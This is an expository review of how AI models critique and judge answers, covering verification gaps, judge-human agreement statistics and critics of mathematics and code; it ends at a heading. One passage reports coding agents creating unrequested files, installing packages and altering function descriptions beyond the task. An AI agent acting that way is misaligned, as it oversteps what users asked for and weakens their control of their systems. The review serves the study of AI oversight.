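- **Discriminating:** the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it considers less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less serious valid critique.

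On the artificial tasks, a program replaced the person. The researchers then measured how often the chosen answer beat a single answer from the same model. Choosing at random would give 50%, and choosing perfectly would give 75%.

Discriminating and critiquing both beat generating, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. Discriminating did better than critiquing on summaries and on 3-SAT, even though a 3-SAT critique only has to name one clause. Critiquing did better on addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text. The 3-SAT result shows that a model can tell something is wrong and may still fail to name the flaw, even when the flaw is trivial to confirm.

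The comparison favours critiquing because a person or program discarded the invalid critiques, while nobody corrected the model's verdicts. Saunders and colleagues think this explains why critiquing did better on the simpler tasks. Critiquing did worse on summaries and 3-SAT despite this advantage, which makes those results more informative.

A model may rate a summary as bad for reasons that aren't flaws anyone could name. The researchers suggest that it could detect a particular contractor's style and predict criticism because that person's answers tend to attract it. Other reasons are real but hard to put into words. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog.

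### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put a number on the benefit of checking. A model answers a question many times, a checker scores the answers, and the low-scoring answers are dropped or given less weight. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Model f answers, model g checks the answers (often f and g are the same model), and J is the average true score of the answers. The checker's score for an answer is û_g, which the function w turns into a weight. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for those that fail.

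Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 50 times. It then checks its answers, passing 45 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 that pass, 64.3% are right, compared with 50% of all the answers, so the gap is 14.3 percentage points. If it had passed every answer, the gap would be zero.

The same paper defines a relative gap as the improvement on each question divided by the room for improvement, averaged over questions. In this example it is 14.3 / 50, or about 29%. This version is fairer to strong models, since a model already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

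The table shows results for models from one family, Qwen-2, which checked their own answers to school mathematics problems, trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Parameters | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: gap | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.19 | 3.39 | 6.51 | -0.06 | 0.66 | -0.09 |
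| 1.5 billion | 48.82 | 5.27 | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 76.42 | 4.66 | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | -0.07 |
| 72 billion | 81.69 | 2.38 | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

Checking helped with mathematics at every model size but barely helped with trivia. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that lacks a fact can't use it to check an answer.

Sudoku is an exception that shows a check can be trivial for a computer program but too hard for a small language model. To check a finished grid, a solver only has to see that no number repeats in any row, column or box. Yet the three smaller models gained nothing, while the largest nearly tripled its accuracy. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included many worked checks of mathematics but few of Sudoku.

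The size of these gaps depends on how the model checks answers. The figures for mathematics and trivia come from the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". When the smallest model instead reasoned about each mathematics answer before passing or failing it, its gap fell from 3.39 to 0.21.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine tasks. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, it is again 14.3 points. Much as before, checking helped more with mathematics, 3-SAT and Sudoku than with questions about common sense, science or social science, where checking an answer takes about as much knowledge as giving one.

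Strictly speaking, matrix multiplication, another of Lu and colleagues' tasks, has a shortcut for checking, although they write that it has none. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones exposes a wrong product at least half the time. This takes far less work than redoing the multiplication if the matrices are large, but it saves little if they are small, and a model would have to recall the method and use it.

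The benefit of checking one's own work did change. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, two families trained to reason at length, gained very little from it on any task. They may have gained little because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is only suggestive, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the models were also too lenient towards their own answers. They were much more useful for checking other families' answers, so a near-zero gain from self-checking is weak evidence that a model is a bad critic.

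Harder problems may leave more errors to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, three models checked each step of their own solutions. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models caught some of their own errors. This may be because errors are easier to find in a finished answer. *VeriHarness* (2026) notes that several attempts at the same task may disagree, which shows the checker where to look, and that the checker can then look up a single doubtful claim.

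The result for trivia also needs qualification. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm these facts before they could recall them. Something similar happened with real facts that the web covers only moderately well, such as the scores of basketball games from around 2013. GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked for it, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

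The difference is smaller than it looks, because yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. A model that knew half of the scores and guessed the rest would answer 75% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with GPT 5.4's average of 84%. The wrong scores were also supplied to the model, whereas Song and colleagues had models check their own wrong answers. The two results are compatible, because a model with a false belief will probably state it and then approve it when checking.

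Davidson and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort hardly changed how well models recalled or checked facts, whereas it removed the problem altogether in the logic puzzles. Longer reasoning can help a model combine the clues it is given, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

All of these gap measurements need a true score for each answer, so they come from tasks with a right answer. Davidson and colleagues describe an "aesthetic" gap, as when people recognise great prose they couldn't write, but note that such work is hard to measure objectively. For translation or chat, one could replace the true score with human ratings, but the gap would then measure how well the checker predicts people's opinions.

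A correct check may also have no effect on what the model does next. Kawada and Kellis tested separately whether models could judge a suggested answer and whether they adopted it when solving the problem. On logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong suggestions that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. Rejecting a suggestion influenced the model's own answer most where checking took the least effort, but a model's verdict on an answer and its behaviour when solving the problem should be tested separately.

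### When is checking as hard as producing, or harder?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), argues that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
2. Checking an answer takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many answers at once.
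4. The result of the check closely follows the answer's real quality.
5. It is easy to rank answers to the same problem from better to worse.

When a mathematics problem has a known final answer, people agree on what counts as correct, and many solutions can be checked quickly and reliably. Translation and chat often lack that agreement, which makes it hard to tell how closely a check tracks quality. Wei notes that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or good software tests in advance. Sometimes they can check a solution without solving the problem themselves. *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training tasks for language models, makes Sudoku puzzles by blanking out cells in a finished grid and then checks solutions against the rules.

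A user who asks a model to critique a solution to a competition problem usually has no answer key, so the model must follow the reasoning or solve the problem itself. This is the main reason a verifiable task can still be hard to critique.

Some answers take about as long to check as to produce. Wei's examples are adding two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing program to see whether it works. Others take longer to check. Checking every statement in an essay can be more work than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Splitting the question up doesn't always help. Saunders and colleagues imagine a plan to solve climate change that raises difficult economic questions, whose answers depend in turn on predictions about the climate.

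One of Wei's examples of easy checking seems too optimistic. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but according to Wei any layperson can quickly check that it works. A layperson can see that the pages load and the photos appear, but can't easily tell whether a stranger could read their private messages. Someone can show that the site is insecure by demonstrating one way in, but showing that it is secure would require ruling out every way in, including those nobody has thought of yet.

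## How closely can a model match people who disagree with each other?

Two people who rate the same chat reply often give it different scores. When researchers evaluate a model judge by its agreement with people, these differences limit how high even a perfect judge can score. A correlation of 0.4 on a subjective task may therefore mean that the judge is poor, or that the raters disagree so much that a good judge could hardly have done better. Two formulas that psychologists developed for mental tests in the early twentieth century help to distinguish these cases.

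### How disagreement lowers the score

The attenuation formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × raters' reliability)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in a set of scores is repeatable rather than random. The true correlation is the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' scores if neither had any random error. If the raters are interchangeable, the correlation between two raters' scores gives the reliability of one rater's scores.

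In one set of ratings discussed below, two people's scores correlated at 0.474 on average. A judge that always gave the average score of a very large number of such raters would still correlate with a single rater at only √0.474, or about 0.69.

Averaging several raters cancels some of their noise. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

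where r is the reliability of one rater. For three raters this is 3 × 0.474 / (1 + 2 × 0.474), or about 0.73. The perfect judge's correlation with their average would be √0.73, or about 0.85. The judge is the same as before, and only the scores it has to match are better.

| Scores to match | Reliability | Correlation of a perfect judge | Correlation of one more typical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
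| Average of two raters | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Average of three raters | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

A judge can agree with a person more closely than two people agree with each other, although researchers often call human agreement a ceiling. Noise in both people's scores lowers their agreement, whereas a judge may add very little noise. Two people's scores correlate at 0.47. A perfectly consistent judge can reach that correlation with a person if its scores correlate at only 0.69 with the common view, which is also the figure for a single rater. Matching human agreement therefore means being about as good as one more rater, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

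The limit hardly matters when raters nearly always agree. The nine people in Tiwari's study agreed so closely that a perfect judge could have reached 0.98 against any one of them.

### Judges that agree with people more than people do

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored model outputs about images and could see the benchmark's reference explanation as they did so. A judge's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.532 and 0.581 with each person, while the people averaged 0.531 with one another. The judge reached 0.729 against the majority label, but that figure isn't comparable with those for pairs of people, because a majority of four is less noisy than one person.

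In a fairer comparison from the same work, the judge's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four people's scores, while each person's scores correlated at 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. The judge still had a small advantage because its target averaged four people instead of three. Adjusting for this with the Spearman-Brown formula lowers its correlation to about 0.68, which is still higher than any of the four people's.

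*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, reports a kappa of 0.63 between its judge and people, compared with 0.56 between one person and another. However, the people saw the judge's written evidence before marking each criterion pass or fail, which may have drawn them towards its verdict. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people and a judge decided whether responses broke a specific rule, the judge scored 0.71, slightly below the human level of 0.76. With 90 cases, that difference is too small to mean much.

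The choice of items can also make a model judge falsely appear to beat a panel of human raters. If researchers pick items on which the panel disagreed, the panel's agreement on them will be low partly by chance, and this selection doesn't lower the agreement of a judge from outside the panel in the same way. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that even a human judge can seem to beat the panel for this reason. It proposes treating the judge as one more rater and comparing the judge's agreement with one person to the agreement between two people.

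### The same judges on different kinds of quality

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets. Its collection of datasets, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to JudgeBench, the benchmark of right and wrong answers described earlier. GPT-4o's kappa with the human raters ranged from -0.24 on the safety of chat replies, where people disagree a lot, to 0.84 on which response follows an instruction better. On datasets with graded scores, its Spearman correlation with the raters ranged from 0.17 on a set of Chinese-English translations to 0.82 on worked solutions to school mathematics.

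The kind of task explains only part of the range. The results above seem to support the belief that judges are better on mathematics, but GPT-4o reached 0.78 on recipe quality and only 0.49 to 0.57 on three other sets of reasoning steps. It also reached 0.54 on an older set of Chinese-English translations, three times its result on the newer set.

Disagreement among raters doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o matches people poorly on some tasks. Where several people had rated the same items, Bavaresco and colleagues calculated how well one person's ratings correlated with the pooled ratings. For open-ended conversations about set topics, the correlation was 0.56 for one person and 0.26 for GPT-4o. The researchers call the human figures upper bounds, but GPT-4o exceeded the one for recipes, with 0.78 against 0.65. The human figures are also probably a little too high, because each person's own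 ratings seem to have been in the pool.

These models are from 2024, and later studies have used newer judges and more careful comparisons. The datasets also differ in their texts, raters and rubrics, so it is hard to say why a judge does well on one and badly on another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) varied only the rubric and kept the texts, judges and raters the same.

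The researchers used 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages, such as which documents a person needs to open a bank account. Three people and five models, among them GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored every answer on three rubrics. Task quality covers whether the answer meets verifiable requirements, linguistic acceptability covers whether it sounds grammatical and natural to a native speaker, and hallucination covers whether it contains unsupported content. They class the last two as subjective.

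| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge-person agreement as a share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

The human raters disagreed more on the two subjective rubrics, which lowers every judge's score there. The attenuation formula can remove this effect by dividing each judge-human agreement figure by the square root of the human-human figure. The result estimates how well a typical judge tracked the raters' common view. These estimates are about 0.61 for task quality, 0.35 for linguistic acceptability and 0.40 for hallucinations, compared with 0.69, 0.60 and 0.60 for a single human rater. So noise in the human scores explains only a small part of the judges' lower scores on the subjective rubrics.

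Mukherjee and colleagues also show how easily a mismatched comparison could have hidden this. On task quality, the judges scored 0.519 against the average of all three people, where another typical rater would score about 0.59. Comparing that 0.519 with the 0.474 between two people would make the judges look better than people. To avoid this problem, they held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. The best judge then did slightly better than the held-out person on task quality, but no judge did on either subjective rubric.

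Judges on a panel can agree with each other without agreeing as well with people. In the table, two judges of linguistic acceptability agreed with each other as much as two people did, but neither agreed nearly as well with the people. A developer who saw only the agreement between judges might have concluded that they were fine. On a separate set of medical questions, pairs of judges choosing between two answers had an average kappa of 0.445 with each other and only 0.128 with people. The researchers say the judges tended to overlook whether the person asking could afford or reach the care on offer, but the researchers illustrate this with only four hand-picked questions.

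On task quality, the average of two judges was enough to beat one held-out person. Mukherjee and colleagues are probably too pessimistic in concluding that no panel of such judges would ever do so on the subjective rubrics. Their estimate assumes that the gain shrinks by the same factor with each extra judge, but under the Spearman-Brown formula the gains shrink more slowly. The two formulas together closely reproduce the measured results on hallucinations for panels of two to five judges, and they suggest that about eight similar judges would match one person.

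That would still compare eight judges with one person, though, and averaging improves people's ratings too. After correcting for noise on both sides, the correlation between an unlimited panel of judges and an unlimited panel of people would be roughly 0.83 on task quality, 0.67 on hallucinations and 0.58 on linguistic acceptability. More judges of the same kind can't raise these figures, because the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the judges and the people value or notice.

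The evidence for a link with verifiability is weaker than the evidence for a gap, because it comes from only one verifiable rubric. People agreed on task quality at only 0.474, which is low for something with a checkable answer, and whether a claim is unsupported is arguably more a matter of fact than of taste. The pattern appeared in all three subject areas, but the amount by which judges agreed more with each other than with people varied greatly by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

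### Have judges already reached the human level?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about model judges in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They review earlier work and write that well-prompted judges in subjective domains are "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling". One of their main examples is the original MT-Bench study, in which GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus on chat replies more often than individual people did.

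The researchers' own evidence is less favourable. They had models score 74 real conversations in which one person gave another emotional support. The main judge's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three judges from other companies. The judges' scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, which were available for about 65 of the conversations. The researchers compared this with a human level of about 0.45, so the judges seem to come close.

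That comparison has several problems. The 0.45 comes from earlier studies of conversation quality, not from people who scored these conversations with the same rubric. The participants also rated conversations they had taken part in, which is different from judging someone else's. Many of them gave the same high marks, and Kendall's tau, a measure that allows for such ties, was only 0.15. Tau tends to be lower than Spearman correlation, so not all of that drop reflects weaker agreement. And if the reliability of one person's ratings is 0.45, a perfect judge could reach a correlation of √0.45, or 0.67, with them, so a judge at 0.40 would be close to the level of another person but well below that limit.

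To settle the question, a study would need to have several people score the same items with the same rubric as the judge, then compare the judge's scores and one held-out person's scores with the average of the remaining people's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack such a test and suggest one with at least 30 conversations and three annotators, one of them trained in mental health. Thirty conversations would be too few to settle much, because a measured correlation of 0.45 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.70.

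Mukherjee and colleagues ran the closest large-scale version of this test, and their judges fell clearly short on the subjective rubrics. The judges that matched people in the image and voice studies had more specific instructions, with a reference explanation in one case and narrow pass-or-fail criteria in the other. From this evidence, I think how precisely the rubric defines a good answer matters at least as much as the subject, but nobody has yet varied the two separately on the same items.

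### Noise or a different view?

The formulas assume that raters differ from one common view only by random error. But people may hold different views and apply them consistently. Suppose half the raters like short answers and the other half like detailed ones. Their average is a view that nobody holds, and correcting for noise would treat a real difference in taste as random error. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people to rate the same items again, since someone who repeats their own marks but differs from everyone else isn't rating at random.

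Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reports results from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that two groups of people had rated. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did, and a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The two groups seem to have been rating different things, so a judge could hardly have matched both. Bavaresco and colleagues found that models were closer to non-experts across their graded datasets, so there's no general rule that judges match experts better.

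In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at where such differences come from. They separated perception (which of two responses is clearer, more detailed or more accurate) from prioritisation (how much each quality counts towards the final choice). They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities.

Model judges often agreed on individual qualities but chose different winners. In one pair of home-workout plans, 8 of 19 judges preferred one plan and 11 preferred the other. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently rated the first more insightful. Across the collection, two judges agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of individual qualities when they chose different winners, and on 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude two judges with severe position bias and every comparison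 on which a judge changed its answer when the order was reversed, which removes many of the hard cases. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 selected pairs, agreeing 57.6% of the time on the overall winner and 92.8% of the time on individual qualities.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. Estimates of the same judge's weights from two separate halves of the data matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986, but the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. Correcting for noise with the attenuation formula would raise that correlation to 0.67 at most, so noise explains little of the difference between judges. For instance, one version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while a later version gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

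Average agreement on individual qualities is high, but it is lower for correctness, which matters for code and mathematics. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time and on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. Disagreements about correctness can't all be differences in taste, because at least one judge is often wrong. Low agreement between judges may therefore come from different priorities in some cases and from errors in others.

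Changing a judge's priorities can bring it closer to the labels it is meant to match. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons fixed and learned new weights from the labels of the target dataset. Average agreement on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one dataset where differences in style made the right label easy to guess. Without that dataset, the gain was about 4 points instead of 5.5. Longer responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so no single set of weights could suit both.

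### When two experts agree and the third does not

A judge's average agreement with a group of people can look good even if it ignores some of them. If two of three raters always agree and the third's scores are unrelated to theirs, the three pairwise correlations are 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33. A judge that copies the majority correlates with the three raters at 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67, twice the average among the raters themselves.

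*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this in legal essays. Three examiners for the Thai bar exam and 26 models marked the same 15 essays out of 10, five for each of three questions. Both groups used the same official marking rules and model answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three of the leading models.

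On two of the three questions, the models and the examiners both had an alpha of 0.75. Nearly all of the models' apparent advantage in reliability came from three answers to the remaining question. Each gave the right conclusion about whether a company was bound by a deal but didn't cite the decisive section of the law, an exception that protects outsiders who act in good faith. Under the marking rules, a right conclusion earns 7 or 8 with good reasoning and at most 1 with unusable reasoning. The rules don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing.

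| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three of these models named the missing section in their explanations and, like the examiners, had to decide how much it mattered. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, close to or above the marks of examiners B and C. Three averaged between those marks and examiner A's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, and not consistently, with marks of 5.5, 1 and 0.5.

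Ordinary agreement figures wouldn't show this. Across all 15 answers, the examiners' marks had an average correlation of 0.60 with one another, while GPT-5.5 Pro's had an average correlation of 0.70 with theirs. By that measure the model looks better than an examiner, even though it gave the three disputed answers an average of 7.3 and examiner A gave them an average of 1.3. Developers who choose the judge that agrees best with a panel will tend to pick one that follows the majority where the rules are unclear.

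The study is small, and the researchers' estimate for the examiners' alpha has a 95% range from -0.09 to 0.71. It's hard to judge from three examiners how common A's reading is among Thai examiners in general, and the 26 models' opinions aren't independent because the models were trained on similar text. The models may not even have followed B and C, since several of their marks, such as the 5.5s in the table, are close to the average of the three examiners' marks, which none of the examiners gave.

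The Bar Council could settle how to mark those three answers by adding a line to the marking rules on how many marks to deduct for a missing section. Using more raters or a stronger model wouldn't settle it.

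## How well do models check mathematics and code?

The Thai examiners disagreed because their marking rules left a gap. Such gaps are less of a problem in mathematics and code, where people mostly agree on what makes an answer correct, but some ways of checking an answer are more thorough than others. A quick check is to compare the final answer with a known one, or to run tests on a program. A more thorough check is to read the steps or the code for mistakes. The strictest is to write a formal proof in a language precise enough for a computer to confirm every step.

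| Way of checking | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers or running tests | The answer matches, or the program works on the tested inputs | The reasoning, or what the program does on other inputs |
| Reading the steps or the code | The reader found no mistake | Anything the reader overlooked |
| Computer-checked proof | The theorem, as written, follows from the definitions | The theorem may not say what its author meant |

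### Comparing answers and running tests

Checking an answer against an answer key can require a language model because the same answer can be written in many forms. If the key gives "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)", "all real numbers except −4" is also right, but a program that compares text would reject it. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers to olympiad problems with the key. People marked 800 of the same answers, and the model agreed with them on 791. It accepted one wrong answer and rejected eight right ones.

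So models are very good at this job, but a matching answer doesn't show that the reasoning was right. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) give an example in *CRITICBENCH* (unrelated to the benchmark of that name that became *CRITICEVAL*). One machine makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and another makes one every 9 minutes, and the question is how long they take to make 10 between them. After 36 minutes they have made 6 and 4, so the answer is 36, which is option C. A model calculated that the first machine alone would need 60 minutes and the second alone 90, concluded that together they would need 120, and answered "C) 120". The automatic marker checked only the letter, so it marked the answer correct.

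Tests on code can miss errors in the same way. In another example from Lin and colleagues, a function has to pick out the words in a sentence that have a prime number of letters. The model's program keeps only words of 2, 3, 5 or 7 letters. It passes every test because the longest word in the tests has nine letters, but it would leave out "mathematics", which has 11.

Right answers with faulty reasoning are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions by open models that ended in the right answer. They found mistakes in 3.5% of the solutions to school mathematics problems, 18.8% for a set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two harder sets with many olympiad problems. These figures exclude solutions on which the experts couldn't agree, and today's models would surely make fewer mistakes on the same problems. However,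 the error rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote the solutions, so newer models may show the same pattern on problems that are hard for them.

Marks for full proofs are also much lower than marks for short answers. Grok 4 gave the right short answer to 73.1% of the 400 olympiad problems in Luong and colleagues' collection. On a separate set of proof problems, where experts gave credit only for sound reasoning, it earned 46.7% of the marks on the easier half and 18.6% on the harder half. The two sets contain different problems, so faulty reasoning doesn't account for the whole gap.

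Checking only the result of code, for example by running tests, can also miss other things a program or agent did. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed to do what was asked in only 1% of the tasks that involved writing a function. But it created unrequested files in 4.7% of them and made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing packages, in 9.8%. Another agent, OpenHands with GPT-5, altered the written description of the function in 59.3% of tasks. Many of these changes are probably harmless, and a language model judged some of the categories of behavior.

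### Early tests of models that read solutions

To find such problems, a critic has to read the solution. Lin and colleagues tested how well models do this in five areas of reasoning: mathematics, code, common sense, symbolic tasks (such as working out dates) and algorithmic tasks (such as counting objects). They collected 3,825 answers from eight models and asked the critics whether each was correct. The scores below are F1 for finding wrong answers, multiplied by 100, from tests in which the critics first saw a few worked examples.

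| Area | Average of 15 models | GPT-4 | Random guessing | Rejecting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.3 | 92.6 | 57.1 | 80 |
| Code | 49.2 | 91.4 | 55.7 | 77 |
| Common sense | 54.1 | 71.6 | 46.8 | 61 |
| Symbolic tasks | 49.7 | 90.8 | 40.8 | 51 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 26.8 | 63.5 | 40.5 | 51 |

The average model did worse than guessing on mathematics and code, while GPT-4 did very well on both. In *CRITICEVAL*, GPT-4 also had much less trouble with these subjects than weaker critics did.

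The last column, calculated from the share of wrong answers in each area, shows that a critic can get a high F1 score by rejecting every answer. About two thirds of the mathematics answers were wrong, so rejecting all of them would score 80. GPT-3.5 scored 73.1 on code, less than it would have got by rejecting everything. GPT-4 scored 21 points higher on mathematics than on common sense, partly because a larger share of the mathematics answers were wrong. GPT-4 had also helped to label the answers, although people settled the cases where it disagreed with the automatic marker. A fairer test would report separately how many wrong answers the critic missed and how many right ones it rejected.

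In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied written critiques of code. In one example, a user wants a Python function that opens only files inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's location starts with "/safedir". The critic points out that this is insecure, because someone could give another folder a similar name. A file in /safedir2, for instance, would pass the check. Ordinary tests would probably miss this flaw, because whoever wrote them would have to think of it first.

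The researchers wanted code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also tested an existing critic on the code, and were asked to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to write the kind of critique that ranked highly.

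For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code themselves. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers. Raters preferred the model's critique to the human one more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally. According to McAleese and colleagues, the main reason was that people made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to find.

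But the models invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or add comments, their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer false or trivial complaints.

Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and adding a bonus for each extra comment when picking the best. They didn't know which balance would be most useful. It probably depends on the job, since a bank reviewing its payment system can tolerate many more false alarms than a student checking whether an exercise is finished.

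CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. In roughly three quarters of those flagged answers, the reported problem was false or not very important.

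The study has two other limitations. The raters could see a description of the known bug, which made it easier to recognise a good critique. The programs were also short, with no multi-file projects to search, so the results don't show how well the critics would find bugs that depend on code in several places.

### Finding the first wrong step

Solutions in mathematics come in steps, so a test can check whether a critic finds the first mistake. Zheng and colleagues built *ProcessBench* to do this with 3,400 solutions. In one of them, a model has to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. Then it uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs, and gets a wrong answer. A critic must identify the step that uses this rule and gets no credit for naming a later one. If a solution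 has no mistake, the critic must say so.

At least three people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics checked each solution. They hesitated over the harder problems even though they didn't have to solve them, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed. The first three experts had all named the same step in only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest set.

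For each critic, the table gives the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first mistake and, after the slash, the share of correct solutions it didn't pass.

| Critic | School mathematics | Competition problems (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% / 8.8% | 54.4% / 23.4% | 45.8% / 41.6% | 45.2% / 34.4% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% / 2.1% | 83.5% / 4.9% | 80.2% / 4.4% | 74.8% / 8.3% |
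| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.3% / 2.1% | 36.7% / 4.2% | 25.3% / 4.1% | 24.1% / 7.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% / 4.7% | 78.1% / 20.7% | 61.4% / 45.4% | 55.7% / 32.0% |

GPT-4o got worse at both finding mistakes and recognizing correct solutions as the problems got harder. On OlympiadBench, it missed the first mistake in more than half of the flawed solutions and failed to accept about four in ten correct ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, was far better at both.

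### Checking olympiad proofs

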